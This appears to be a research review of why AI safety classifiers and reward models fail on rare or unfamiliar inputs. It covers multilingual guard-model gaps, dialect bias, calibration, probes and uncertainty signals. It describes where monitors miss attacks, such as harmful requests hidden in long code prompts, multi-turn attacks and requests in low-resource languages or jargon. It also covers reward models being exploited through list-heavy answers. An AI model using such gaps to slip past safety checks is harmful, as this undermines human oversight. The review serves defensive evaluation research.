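Recall also doesn't count false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 1% of harmless messages, a million messages will produce 9,990 false alarms and about 940 correct flags. Developers may respond by raising the threshold, which lowers recall most for types of harm that score close to it.

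### Guard models across languages

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters of these were machine translations of English data. To compare guard models, they used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that are really harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

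The table shows F1 scores on two sets of messages, each in English and in other languages. The non-English versions of the OpenAI Moderation set were machine-translated from English.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, other languages | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| DuoGuard | 70.9 | 49.4 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
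| PolyGuard, 7B | 74.4 | 69.5 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 69.3 | 63.0 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

All four models did worse outside English, by 2 to 47 points. On other datasets, DuoGuard caught 93.7% of toxic texts in English and 0.7% in Ukrainian. The English and Ukrainian datasets contain different texts, so this difference may not be due to language alone.

Official support for a language doesn't guarantee good results in it. Llama Guard 3 supports English, Portuguese and Thai, but it caught 40% of toxic texts in English, 54% in Portuguese and 12% in Thai. Some of these texts may not break any of its rules, which cover hazards such as crime and hate more than ordinary rudeness. Its scores varied much less when the same test was translated into five other languages, ranging from 74.6 to 79.9 across the six languages in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and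 Alignment* (2025). The paper also found that letting a model reason before it answers can widen the gaps between languages.

Tests in African languages produced some of the weakest results. For *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognizing a sensitive topic. The researchers had the requests translated into ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations and labeled the requests.

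Scores are F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, so random guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models were more inclined to flag harmless requests. General-purpose models often did better, and one with 9 billion parameters, adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%.

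Azime and colleagues then trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on an expanded version of their data, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger. This suggests that a lack of suitable training examples caused some of the failures. However, the training and test data came from similar processes, so the classifier may also have learned the style of the test.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 chatbot configurations, rather than separate classifiers, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A classifier may not need labeled examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a small classifier that was trained on only a few high-resource languages but covers 100, with results competitive with those of large guard models.

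In these comparisons, a language's rarity is assumed from its general status, not measured by counts in each model's training data. The comparisons also can't separate the effects of too little pretraining text from those of too few labeled harmful examples.

### Translation, labels and tokens

Translation can change whether a message is harmful, but it seldom did in the PolyGuard data. Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 samples per language. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100, and the majority labels for the original and translated texts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the chatbot study, overall translation quality correlated little with the gap between languages on a given prompt, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme gaps.

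**Label noise** may matter more. Individual raters in the PolyGuard study often disagreed about what counts as harmful (alpha = 0.46). Label errors distort results most for rare harms. Suppose a test contains 200 messages with a rare harm and 10,000 harmless ones, and annotators mistakenly give 1% of the harmless messages the rare label. A perfect classifier would flag only 200 of the 300 messages with that label, so its measured recall would be 67%.

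Tokenizers often split words in less common languages into more pieces, so a classifier with a fixed length limit can read less text in those languages. Azime and colleagues compared their own detector of chatbot refusals with an older one that accepts only short inputs and doesn't cover African languages. The new detector scored over 90 and the older one below 70. Because the detectors differ in both input length and language coverage, the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

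Poor language skills can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. In African languages, chatbots often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, not because they refused. If chatbots became more fluent in these languages, some of this apparent safety would disappear.

### Dialects and false alarms

Research on false alarms began well before chatbots. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. In one, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by self-identified African Americans. In the other, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that every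 classifier predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard English.

In both cases, the researchers measured how classifiers and labels treated the dialect, not how rare it was in the training data. The labels were part of the problem. A 2022 study found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. More examples labeled the same way would teach a classifier the same bias more reliably.

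Words for groups of people can cause similar errors if most training examples that mention a group are abusive. Reward models may also have this problem. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a popular toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

Rarity could still contribute to the dialect errors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that automated filters disproportionately remove African American English from pretraining data. A biased filter would make the dialect rarer in the next model's training data, so that model's errors on the dialect could come from either rarity or bias.

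### Specialist meanings and uncommon categories

Some requests look harmless unless the reader knows a technical term. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." Here the common word "haircut" has a rare meaning from finance, a reduction in the value assigned to a risky asset. Hiding one can mislead a lender.

To cover such cases, the researchers collected 2,646 terms from finance, medicine and law and had a language model write harmful and harmless requests about them. Domain experts annotated the 2,275 examples in their test set. The guard model they trained on this kind of data beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on responses.

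Choi and colleagues chose terms that were technical and sensitive, so we can only presume that each meaning is rare. They also trained their model on examples produced in much the same way as the test examples, which may explain part of its advantage. Filtering removed 4.8% of the specialist examples because three language models didn't agree on a category, and these may include some of the hardest cases. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. For example, a request for how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting is labeled harmful, though this isn't always illegal.

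The rare categories of harm vary with the source of the examples. The most common categories were non-violent crimes and hate in the English dataset that Kumar and colleagues translated, but sex crimes and sexual content in their sample of real chatbot conversations. A guard model trained on only one source could have few examples of a category that is common in the other. When Kumar and colleagues added real conversations to the translated data, their models became more robust across different tests.

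In the AfriGuard tests, models often did worst at identifying "systematic risk" and "ethical risk". Extreme imbalance between categories can in theory cause minority collapse, in which a classifier no longer distinguishes the small classes, but these two categories are also broad and hard to define. When a request fitted several categories, annotators had to choose the most apparent violation, so a classifier could recognize a request as harmful and still lose points for naming a different category. The share of requests in each category that a classifier flags as harmful, whatever category it names, would better show which harms get through.

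### Probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They varied the format of the requests but not the general subject. For the long prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
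|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The mean linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of an attack scores 4 and every other token scores −1. A 100-token attack averages 4 by itself, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is about −0.999, almost the same as without the attack.

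Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of a false alarm. One probe that used maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

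The weighted error in the last column combines these results with tests on other types of prompt. It gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many users. The plain attention probe therefore had a weighted error of 3.5% even though it missed 88% of long attacks. Its weighted error was slightly lower than that of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of long attacks.

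Only the version in the third row was trained on long prompts. The other probes' training data had none, which is better evidence than presuming that long prompts were rare. Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated the misses, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without any long examples, so a probe doesn't necessarily fail on a format missing from its training data.

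Classifiers can also miss forms of harm that were in their training data. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation becomes harmful gradually, even though its training data included such attacks. Multi-turn attacks may be harder to recognize. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that errors in the labels explain some of the poor results.

False alarms were concentrated in harmless messages that resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Every published rate for that test matches a whole number out of 61, so the test seems to contain only 61 conversations, and 11.5% would be seven of them.

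### Are the mistakes confident?

A missed message is less dangerous if the classifier's confidence is low, since the system can then ask for a second check. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculated confidence by applying softmax to a guard model's scores for its two possible labels. They then sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin m contains n(m) of the N predictions, the expected calibration error is

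ECE = Σ [n(m) / N] × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

Across nine guard models and 12 benchmarks, even the lowest averages were above 10%, which the researchers describe as poor. WildGuard had the lowest average for requests, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions, including many wrong ones, with 90 to 100% confidence.

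Liu and colleagues compared benchmarks rather than comparing rare harms with common ones. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across sets of requests, but the sets differ in difficulty and in how they define harm, as well as in how familiar their contents are. Wrong labels also inflate the error, because they make a correct, confident prediction count as an overconfident mistake.

Calibration error can hide a rare failure, just as recall can. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example has 95% confidence in every decision. It is perfectly calibrated on the common kind of harm, but its confidence is 55 percentage points too high on the rare kind. When both kinds are grouped in one bin, its average accuracy is 93.9%, so its calibration error is 1.1 percentage points.

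Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all the classifier's scores by the same number T to make the probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues found that it helped when classifiers judged responses. But a single T can't correct overconfidence on a rare kind of harm without making the classifier underconfident on common kinds. Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of messages by risk unchanged, so a rare attack that ranked below thousands of harmless messages would still rank below them.

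### Do smaller classifiers lose rare cases first?

Developers often compress models so they need less memory and computation, either by removing weights (pruning) or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that pruning could remove many of an image classifier's weights with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but that it hurt accuracy on less frequent cases. Heavy pruning affected some groups of images far more than others, while quantization produced a much smaller disparity. The images that pruning affected most were also harder for people to classify, so the results don't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

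Results for guard models of different sizes show a similar pattern, although comparing a small model with a large one isn't a direct test of compression. The PolyGuard models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters had the same training data. Averaging their scores on the four multilingual benchmarks, two of which have two sets of labels, gives:

| Model | English F1 | F1 in other languages |
|---|---|---|
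| PolyGuard, 7B | 83.4 | 66.3 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 82.4 | 58.3 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 8.0 |

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* reports a gap between the best and worst of six languages of about 10 points for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and 5 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Testing only in English would make the smaller model look nearly as good as the larger one. These results are consistent with small models losing accuracy in less common languages first. But they assume which languages are rare, and the same text may take more tokens in those languages, which could make it harder for a small model to process. A direct test would compress one guard model and measure its recall on each kind of harm before and after.

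### Detecting harm with single neurons

If a shortage of labeled examples limits the detection of rare harms, a detector that needs none could help. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons in open models could work as such detectors. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, written descriptions of what they respond to, and the words they promote in the output.

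These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They need no labels, which makes them more attractive for a new or rare type of harm than for a common one with plenty of labels. This advantage is an inference, not a result from comparing rare and common harms. Neurons may also miss rare cases. A neuron that responds strongly to common scams might respond only weakly to an obscure kind of fraud, just as the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages.

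## Can a model's internal state warn that an input is too unfamiliar to trust?

A model's internal state can give some warning that an input is unfamiliar, but current signals miss many errors. One of the better signals comes from a small Google model, where a single direction in the hidden state becomes more active before wrong answers about films, songs and cities. Reward models are harder to check, because several of them can agree on the same mistake.

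Researchers often score a warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A signal that scores well above 0.5 can still miss most wrong answers. If the signal is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a system that accepts false alarms on 10% of the right answers catches about 18% of the wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.6, and about 34% at 0.73.

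### Counts and perplexity

Training counts measure rarity directly, but they predict errors only weakly. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares them with the log probabilities a 7-billion-parameter model gave its own answers. When the model had to answer from memory, it was somewhat more accurate on questions whose wording was common in the corpus, and the counts predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the counts had no measurable relationship with errors, presumably because the model didn't need to remember anything. Log probabilities were the best single predictor throughout.

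A high count for the answer itself can even be a sign of error. Very common answers were often wrong, which the paper attributes to memorized or formulaic text, while answers below a certain count tended to be genuine names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes one way a model could arrive at a common but wrong answer. Suppose the details in a prompt point to a little-known physicist, but Einstein appears with the same topic far more often in the training data. The model may then answer "Einstein" because the common association outweighs the evidence in the prompt, even if nothing in the prompt is rare.

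Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, can be computed without access to the training data. High perplexity can reveal garbled text or an unfamiliar language. But the request about "high haircuts" in the ExpGuard data uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so its perplexity probably wouldn't be unusually high.

The perplexity of a model's own output is also a poor guide to the accuracy of longer texts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between the perplexity of generated science articles and their factual accuracy. This is consistent with the good results for log probabilities on short answers, because averaging over a long text dilutes the effect of a single error. If a 100-token passage has an average loss of 1 nat and one invented date has a loss of 4, the date raises the average by only 0.03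 nats.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, on eight datasets, networks' outputs moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. That answer is the share of each label in the training data for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, and the average training value for a network trained with squared error to predict a number. Many people expect neural networks to behave more erratically than this on unfamiliar inputs.

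The explanation starts with what a layer computes:

Wh + b

Here h is the hidden state, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias that is the same for every input. After training, W mainly amplifies the few directions in which training inputs vary. The hidden state of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so Wh is smaller, and the signal weakens further with each layer. By the end of the network, the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what trained image classifiers would output if a late hidden state were zero, and found that it was close to the best single output to give for every input.

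A safety classifier trained mostly on harmless text does best to answer "harmless" when the input gives it no signal. If 1% of its training texts are harmful, its score (the log odds of harm) in that case is log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. If the content of a familiar attack adds 9 to this score, the classifier detects it easily. The table compares the probability of harm this classifier would give as the signal weakens with the probability from a classifier whose training data were half harmful.

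| Signal from the harmful content | Trained on 1% harmful text | Trained on 50% harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (familiar attack) | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 (unfamiliar attack) | 17% | 95% |
| 0 (no signal) | 1% | 50% |

The first classifier would label the attack with no signal as harmless with 99% confidence. Ordinary harmless texts would get similar scores, so the score would not reveal the error. Balanced training data would avoid this, but the classifier would then also be unsure about unfamiliar harmless text, which would cause more false alarms.

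A reward model's predictions should move towards the average reward as inputs become less familiar. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes. A right choice earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. The average reward for choosing any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best choice when the input provides no information. The system abstained more often as noise was added to the images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

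The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine a reward model's average score, but suppose familiar answers score between −2 and 2, and unfamiliar ones drift to the average of 0. A terrible unfamiliar answer would then beat a mediocre familiar one that scores below 0, but not a good one. A chatbot would therefore seldom prefer unfamiliar answers because of this drift, except on prompts where all the familiar answers score badly.

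### Does the drift occur in language models?

The 2023 evidence comes almost entirely from images. The only text test used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews by users who were not in the training data. To make these reviews differ more from the training data, the researchers kept only those the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs closer to the constant.

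On unfamiliar inputs, language models do drift towards a default, but a different one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia and multiple-choice questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. In one dataset, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the fine-tuned model's predictions approached half B and half C. The default therefore came from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not the whole dataset.

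The same was true of reward models that judged whether an answer was correct. Their scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and towards 0 when all of them were wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues found a related pattern in pretrained language models. The less confident a model was about the next token, the closer its prediction came to the overall token frequencies in its training data. Those frequencies are the best prediction a model can make if it must give the same one for every input.

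These results suggest instead that a safety classifier built from a language model will respond to unfamiliar inputs with the label most common among the unfamiliar texts in its fine-tuning data, even if most of the data have the other label. It might miss harmful requests in Bodo if its few Bodo examples were all harmless, or flag every request in Bodo if they were all harmful. This is an inference, since neither study tested a safety classifier.

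The default can also be much worse than an average score. For reinforcement learning on factual accuracy, the 2024 study trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5. Some of that text contained true facts that Llama 2 didn't know, so the reward model learned to give high scores to claims it couldn't check. It greatly overestimated unfamiliar answers. A "conservative" reward model learned from Llama 2's own text instead, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false and so had low scores. The table shows the share of true facts in the text that the final models wrote:

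| Training | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Of two reward models, the conservative one led to about as many true facts as the other but far fewer false ones. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that reward models that score individual steps of a solution gave overestimates, which were larger on problems further from the training data.

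### Length, distance and reconstruction error

If unfamiliar inputs shrink hidden states, a short hidden state could serve as a warning. But in the 2023 study, when Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the hidden states became longer than normal and the outputs moved away from the constant. Random specks on photographs of faces had a similar effect on a network that predicted age. The network predicted higher ages, perhaps because the specks resembled wrinkles. Length may therefore fail against deliberate attacks, the inputs a safety classifier most needs to detect. The study gives no AUROC because it measured how far outputs moved, not how well length predicts individual errors.

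Another option is to measure how far a hidden state is from those of the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures the cosine distance between a response's hidden state in a reward model and the average state for a sample of the training data. Chatbots trained with a stronger penalty for departing from their starting point wrote responses closer to this average, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those responses. Both trends held across all the penalty strengths tested (rank correlations of −1 and 1), so at least one measure must be misleading as a warning sign.

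Distance from the average of the training data can fail to flag an unfamiliar input. If the data form two separate groups, such as English prose and Python code, their average lies in the empty space between them, and a strange mixture of both could be closer to that average than any training example is. Even a good measure of difference from the training data doesn't necessarily predict errors. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one familiar kind of input would look very different from the full training set, although the network might do well on it.

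Reconstruction error, the part of a hidden state that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce, is another promising signal because autoencoders tend to leave out rare features. A rare feature should therefore increase the error whenever it is present. Suppose the error is normally about 10% of the hidden state's squared length, and on one token a missing feature accounts for another 25%. That token would stand out, even though the feature is too rare to affect the average error.

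*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses autoencoders to detect whether an input comes from the training distribution. It distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in their correct labels, and reconstruction error can reveal only the first. If an ordinary word becomes slang for a drug, the correct label may change, but the classifier's hidden state and the reconstruction error stay the same. The error may also be large on harmless inputs, since an autoencoder can miss features irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

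### Known and unknown names

More specific signals have worked better. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

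Researchers scored each latent in a set of sparse autoencoders by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. They calculated this score separately for four types of name and chose the latent with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. The best latents were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Latents for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This is useful evidence because those songs should be almost entirely absent from the data.

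The latents also affected what the models did. When the researchers added the direction for unknown names to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they removed that direction from the weights, it declined much less often. Adding the direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which may be why the model then failed to retrieve facts about it.

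In a separate experiment on the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, the researchers looked for a signal that predicts errors among the questions the model answered. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent responded to statements that something was undisclosed or under investigation. The test covered only films, cities and songs, because the model declined nearly all the questions about players. The researchers didn't count how often the names occurred in the training data, so the latent may reflect difficulty as well as rarity.

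*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's internal warning about unfamiliar inputs can fail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologized and gave no sport. After they artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

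The same features caused a confident error when the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, the name was familiar enough to activate these features even though the model had not learned which papers he wrote. A warning based on how familiar a name is will miss such errors, because accuracy depends on how often the training data mention the person and the fact together.

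The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### When reward models agree

Disagreement among several reward models can be a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined which sample of the corpus they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

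On familiar data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when the researchers used them to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, but they also overestimated the quality of each other's top choices, so their agreement came partly from shared errors.

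A simple calculation shows why disagreement can miss these errors. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c. For n models:

variance of the average error = c + (1 − c)/n

expected variance between the models = 1 − c

With five models and c = 0.9, the average error has a variance of 0.92, almost as large as for one model, while the variance between the models is only 0.1. The models look certain because their errors are similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for chatbots trained on ensembles, where adding models removes independent errors but the chatbot still optimizes any bias the models share.

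Ensembles from separate pretraining runs did help, but some errors remained. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. But after training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both when the full ensemble supplied the reward and when any of three of its five members did so alone. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so people had shown no general preference for them. At 8%, lists weren't rare, so counting how often they appeared in the data would not have predicted this failure.

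Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Even the members that were pretrained separately learned from the same corpus, so they probably shared many of its gaps.

### Later uncertainty methods

Many newer reward models produce an uncertainty estimate u as well as a score r. *RewardUQ* (2026) puts the common designs into one framework, with upper and lower bounds of r + βu and r − βu, where β controls the width of the interval. Using the lower bound penalizes answers with high uncertainty. This only helps if u is large for the answers whose r is too high.

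*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty when a system chooses the best of N answers. A separate function, trained on school math problems, estimates how atypical each answer is. The researchers tested it on harder math and on unrelated reasoning tasks. An unusual but excellent answer could also lose points, so the size of the penalty matters.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. The researchers adjust the ranges on separate data until they contain the true score for a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, and then give less weight to answers with wide ranges. That share is guaranteed for new answers only if they come from the same distribution as the adjustment data, which stops being true as training changes the chatbot. The guarantee also applies only on average, so the ranges could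 still miss the true score for every answer of a rare kind.

### Estimating rare failures directly

Instead of asking whether one input looks unfamiliar, developers can estimate how often a model will fail on inputs they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that a given prompt leads to a harmful output, even if the output is harmless almost every time. They then use the highest values of p in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts. To do this, they convert each p into a score:

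ψ = −log(−log p)

For sufficiently high scores, extreme value theory suggests that the log of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by about the same factor. For example, if the highest p is typically 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Extending the line to 100,000 prompts gives a −log p of about 8.0, or a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

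Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts were far off.

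These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of prompts, but not in the kind. If the test contains no prompts in Bodo, the ten highest scores provide no information about Bodo. The method can therefore predict rare failures on familiar kinds of input, but not the effect of a new kind.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even rarer events in transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated random strings of tokens from eight distributions and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would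 usually find no cases.

One type of method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common, then weights each input that causes the event by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The other type extrapolates from ordinary samples. Its most elaborate version splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both types did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, and extrapolation might work even when nobody can find one.

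*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the problem of estimating a rare event's probability into steps. It estimates the chance of reaching a moderately high score, then the chance of reaching a higher one from there, and multiplies the results. Eight steps with a 10% chance each would give a probability of 1 in 100 million. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste the effort of people checking for them.

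### A fair test of rarity

To find out whether rarity adds anything to these signals, researchers would need to rank inputs by rarity *before* seeing the errors. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any failure by calling its inputs rare. A fair test would look like this:

1. Divide the inputs into slices, such as languages, subjects or formats. Count the examples of each in the pretraining data and in the labeled data, and fix both rankings.
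2. Measure difficulty separately, for example by how often people get the answer right or agree on the label. Also record each input's perplexity.
3. Run the reward model or safety classifier and record its confident errors.
4. Predict the errors from difficulty and perplexity, then add the counts. Compare the two AUROCs on slices that played no part in fitting the predictions.

If the AUROC rises in the last step, rarity provides information that the other measures lack. If it doesn't, rarity could still cause errors by raising perplexity, so the researchers should also report how well the counts predict errors when perplexity is left out.

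Perplexity and word frequency are hard to separate. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compares ratings of how novel a metaphor is with the surprisal of a word, which is its loss in a small Pythia model. The correlation was 0.62 after 268 million training tokens and 0.46 after 15 billion. The word's frequency alone correlated with the ratings at 0.63 at both points. This fits the order in which models learn, since a model early in training has learned little more than how common each word is. If a test compared word frequency with perplexity from such a model, both measures would largely reflect frequency.

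The number of slices also matters more than the number of inputs. With 20 languages, a correlation between rarity and error rate must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however many messages each language has.

No published study seems to have run this test on reward models or safety classifiers. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* comes closest because it compares corpus counts with log probabilities as predictors of the same errors. But it covers question answering and scores individual answers rather than slices ranked in advance. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts with human accuracy, though also only for factual questions. The open OLMo models would be a good place to start, since researchers can search their pretraining and preference data.
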